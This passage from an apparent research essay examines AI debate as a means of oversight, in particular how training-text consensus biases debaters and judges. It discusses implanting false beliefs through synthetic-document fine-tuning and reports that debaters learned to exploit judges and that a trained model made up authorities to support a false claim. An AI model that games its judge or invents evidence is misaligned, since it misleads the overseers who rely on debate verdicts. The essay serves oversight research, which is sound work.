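Some of the twin's advantage would also come from reading about evidence that nobody had in 1930, such as later surveys of the sea floor. Giving all the debaters the same file of evidence would reduce this problem. A judge who knows that continents move might pick that answer whatever the debaters argue, so the debates would have to use questions that few people today could answer.

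The bigger obstacle is that these models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models could identify and date historical events from before their cutoffs. Talkie got 34.5% of them right, and the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, with a 1913 cutoff, got 6.2%. *Chronologic* (2026) found that the conversational version of talkie struggled even to fill in missing passages. Three rounds of argument would probably be too much for it.

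Later knowledge also gets into these models. Talkie learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to long-running series that archives had dated by the year they began. Post-training also introduces modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only answers made from words in the historical source and a short list of common function words.

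Models with more recent cutoffs may be more useful for this purpose. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Models with cutoffs in 2001 and 2010 could debate whether hormone therapy after menopause protects women from heart disease. Many doctors believed it did until a large trial in 2002 found that it did not. However, the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters.

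### Implanted beliefs

Synthetic document fine-tuning can change a belief held by a much more capable model. Researchers use one model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and then train another model on them.

In a debate experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that support a claim and another on documents that reject it. Each trained model would debate a copy of itself before the same judge, who has seen neither set of documents. If the claim won 65% of debates between copies trained on the supporting documents and 55% of debates between the others, half the difference in log-odds would be about 0.2. Neither the truth of the claim nor the judge's lean could explain that difference, because both are the same in the two conditions. The researchers could also mix in dissenting documents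 and vary their share from 50% down to 5%. If the majority side's advantage grew as the dissenting share shrank, that would be direct evidence that the balance of the text creates a strength gap.

This depends on whether the training works. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 spend four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. The trained model usually kept its belief and often tried to convince Claude instead. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. But blatant falsehoods were less firmly held. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An experiment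 should therefore use plausible claims, such as a false detail about how Roman concrete repairs itself.

That test is the closest this method has come to AI debate, but the two models weren't defending assigned sides and no judge chose between them. Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with the invented Dr Anvik changed the judges' training text but not the debaters'.

Training a separate model for every claim is expensive when an experiment needs a hundred claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, an 8-billion-parameter model treated new claims as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. But it gave up these beliefs more easily under challenge than models trained on one claim each. That is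 a serious drawback for debate, which consists largely of challenges. The older method of training one model per claim had the side effect of weakening the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that an implanted belief may be a role the model is playing, or may appear only in some contexts. Researchers would find the first possibility hard to rule out in a debater, which is already playing a role. But this may not matter much here, because the experiment tests whether lopsided text makes a model argue better for one side. That could happen whether or not the model believes the text.

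### Invented worlds with supplied evidence

Another option is to use questions that the training text doesn't cover. The debates about short stories came close to this, but disputes about medicine rarely have a passage that settles them.

Researchers could make an invented world more realistic by simulating research on an imaginary drug. They would decide whether the drug works, generate trials with random error, and put a selection of them in a file for both debaters. In half of the worlds, most trials in the file would support the truth. In the other half, most would be small and misleading, but a few large, careful ones would support the truth. Comparing the two halves would show how much a debater gains from having more studies on its side. The judge would know nothing about the drug beforehand, and using equal numbers of effective and useless drugs would cancel out any general tendency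 to think that drugs work.

This experiment would test only the supply of evidence. Because all the evidence is in the file, it could not show whether a debater remembers more arguments for familiar views or expresses those arguments more fluently. If the imbalance disappeared in invented worlds but persisted in debates on real medical questions, those explanations would become more likely.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

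If debaters choose their sides, they don't have to defend a claim they don't believe. But a debater may choose the side it expects the judge to prefer, as the models in Carro, Mester and colleagues' 2025 experiment often did. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this more when they would be arguing alone, while the two OpenAI models did it more when they would face an opponent. If the judge leans towards the consensus, a debater that correctly rejected the consensus might defend it anyway. The researchers assigned the other side to the opponent, as in the DeepMind open debates, so one debater always dissented, but that debater could still be the weaker one.

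Changing the judges can reduce c. Carro and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models and personas. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Forcing panels of three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Mixed panels don't address the strength gap, however, because every judge reads the same debate.

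Researchers have also trained models to debate, and Carro and colleagues describe two examples. Arnesen and colleagues had models practise against themselves, and judges became more accurate. Wells and colleagues found that training improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Neither group tried to strengthen dissent in particular.

Requiring debaters to be truthful could increase the imbalance, as it did when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims about conspiracy theories. A larger imbalance was good in that case, but it would be bad wherever the model had learned a mistaken consensus.

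### Proposals to strengthen the dissenting side

The dissenting debater could get more documents, more time to reason, or more attempts at each argument. For example, only it could get the extra drafts that Khan and colleagues allowed both debaters.

The unit distance problem gives some reason to think that computation would help. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* suggests that people missed the construction partly because finding it required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro that kind of time. The model worked without internet access for 15 rounds, carrying forward partial results and failed attempts, and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's disproof. So a model can find the case against a belief that prevails in its training text. But the researchers already knew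 that the conjecture was false, and their run doesn't show what a model would produce after the same effort arguing for a false claim.

Developers could train a specialist dissenter to find the best case against accepted views. Training it on synthetic documents could even make it believe those views are wrong, which might remove any reluctance to argue against them. The risk is that it would also believe its own inventions. Sutradhar and Roger's trained model made up authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. Rewarding the specialist only when its dissent is correct would discourage this, but developers would need reliable answers to train on, and they can't get those from expert consensus on questions where the experts are wrong.

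### Proposals to correct the verdict

If researchers had an estimate of s + c, they could leave the debaters alone and subtract it from the log-odds of each verdict for the consensus. The judge would have to give a probability instead of just picking a winner. These would be the results if t were 0.45, s + c were 0.4, and the consensus were wrong on 5% of questions:

| Amount subtracted | Accuracy where the consensus is right | Accuracy where the consensus is wrong | Overall accuracy |
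|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 46% | 74% | 48% |

Subtracting exactly the right amount makes the judge equally accurate on both kinds of question but lowers overall accuracy by eight points. The corrected protocol would score lower than the original on a test labelled by consensus, so developers who choose protocols by test scores would probably reject it.

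Subtracting too much favours fringe claims. If the consensus were mistaken on 50 of 1,000 questions, the dissenting side would win about 284 debates with a false claim and 26 with a true one with no correction. A correction of 1 would raise those numbers to about 510 and 37, so the judge would catch 11 more mistakes in the consensus but make about 226 new errors. Giving the dissenting debater an extra advantage would have the same effect if it made true and false dissent equally more persuasive. It would do better only if it helped true dissent more, for example by turning up evidence that the judge could check.

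One could easily subtract the wrong amount, because even the test with 93 questions of each kind gives only a rough estimate of s + c, and an estimate from one topic could be far too large for another.

Carro, Mester and colleagues propose telling human judges that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, and that the arguments they make against their beliefs can look more elaborate. A judge following this advice would trust the more persuasive debater and distrust an elaborate case. That would move verdicts towards whatever the model believes, which helps only if the model is right. Suppose the model shares the consensus view and the advice shifts the log-odds by 0.3 towards it. Starting from the first row of the table, accuracy would rise from 70% to 76% where the consensus is right and fall from 51% to 44% where it is wrong. A dissenting debater with a lot of good evidence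 might lose because its case looked too elaborate.

A judge could instead discount the more persuasive debater, on the grounds that it had an unfair advantage from arguing for the answer the model believes. That would help when the model's belief was wrong, but it would penalise a debater that was persuasive because it was right. The judge also has no way to tell how much of a debater's persuasiveness comes from belief. Telling the judge which answer the model believes wouldn't solve this, and it would give the judge a reason to skip the arguments and adopt that answer.
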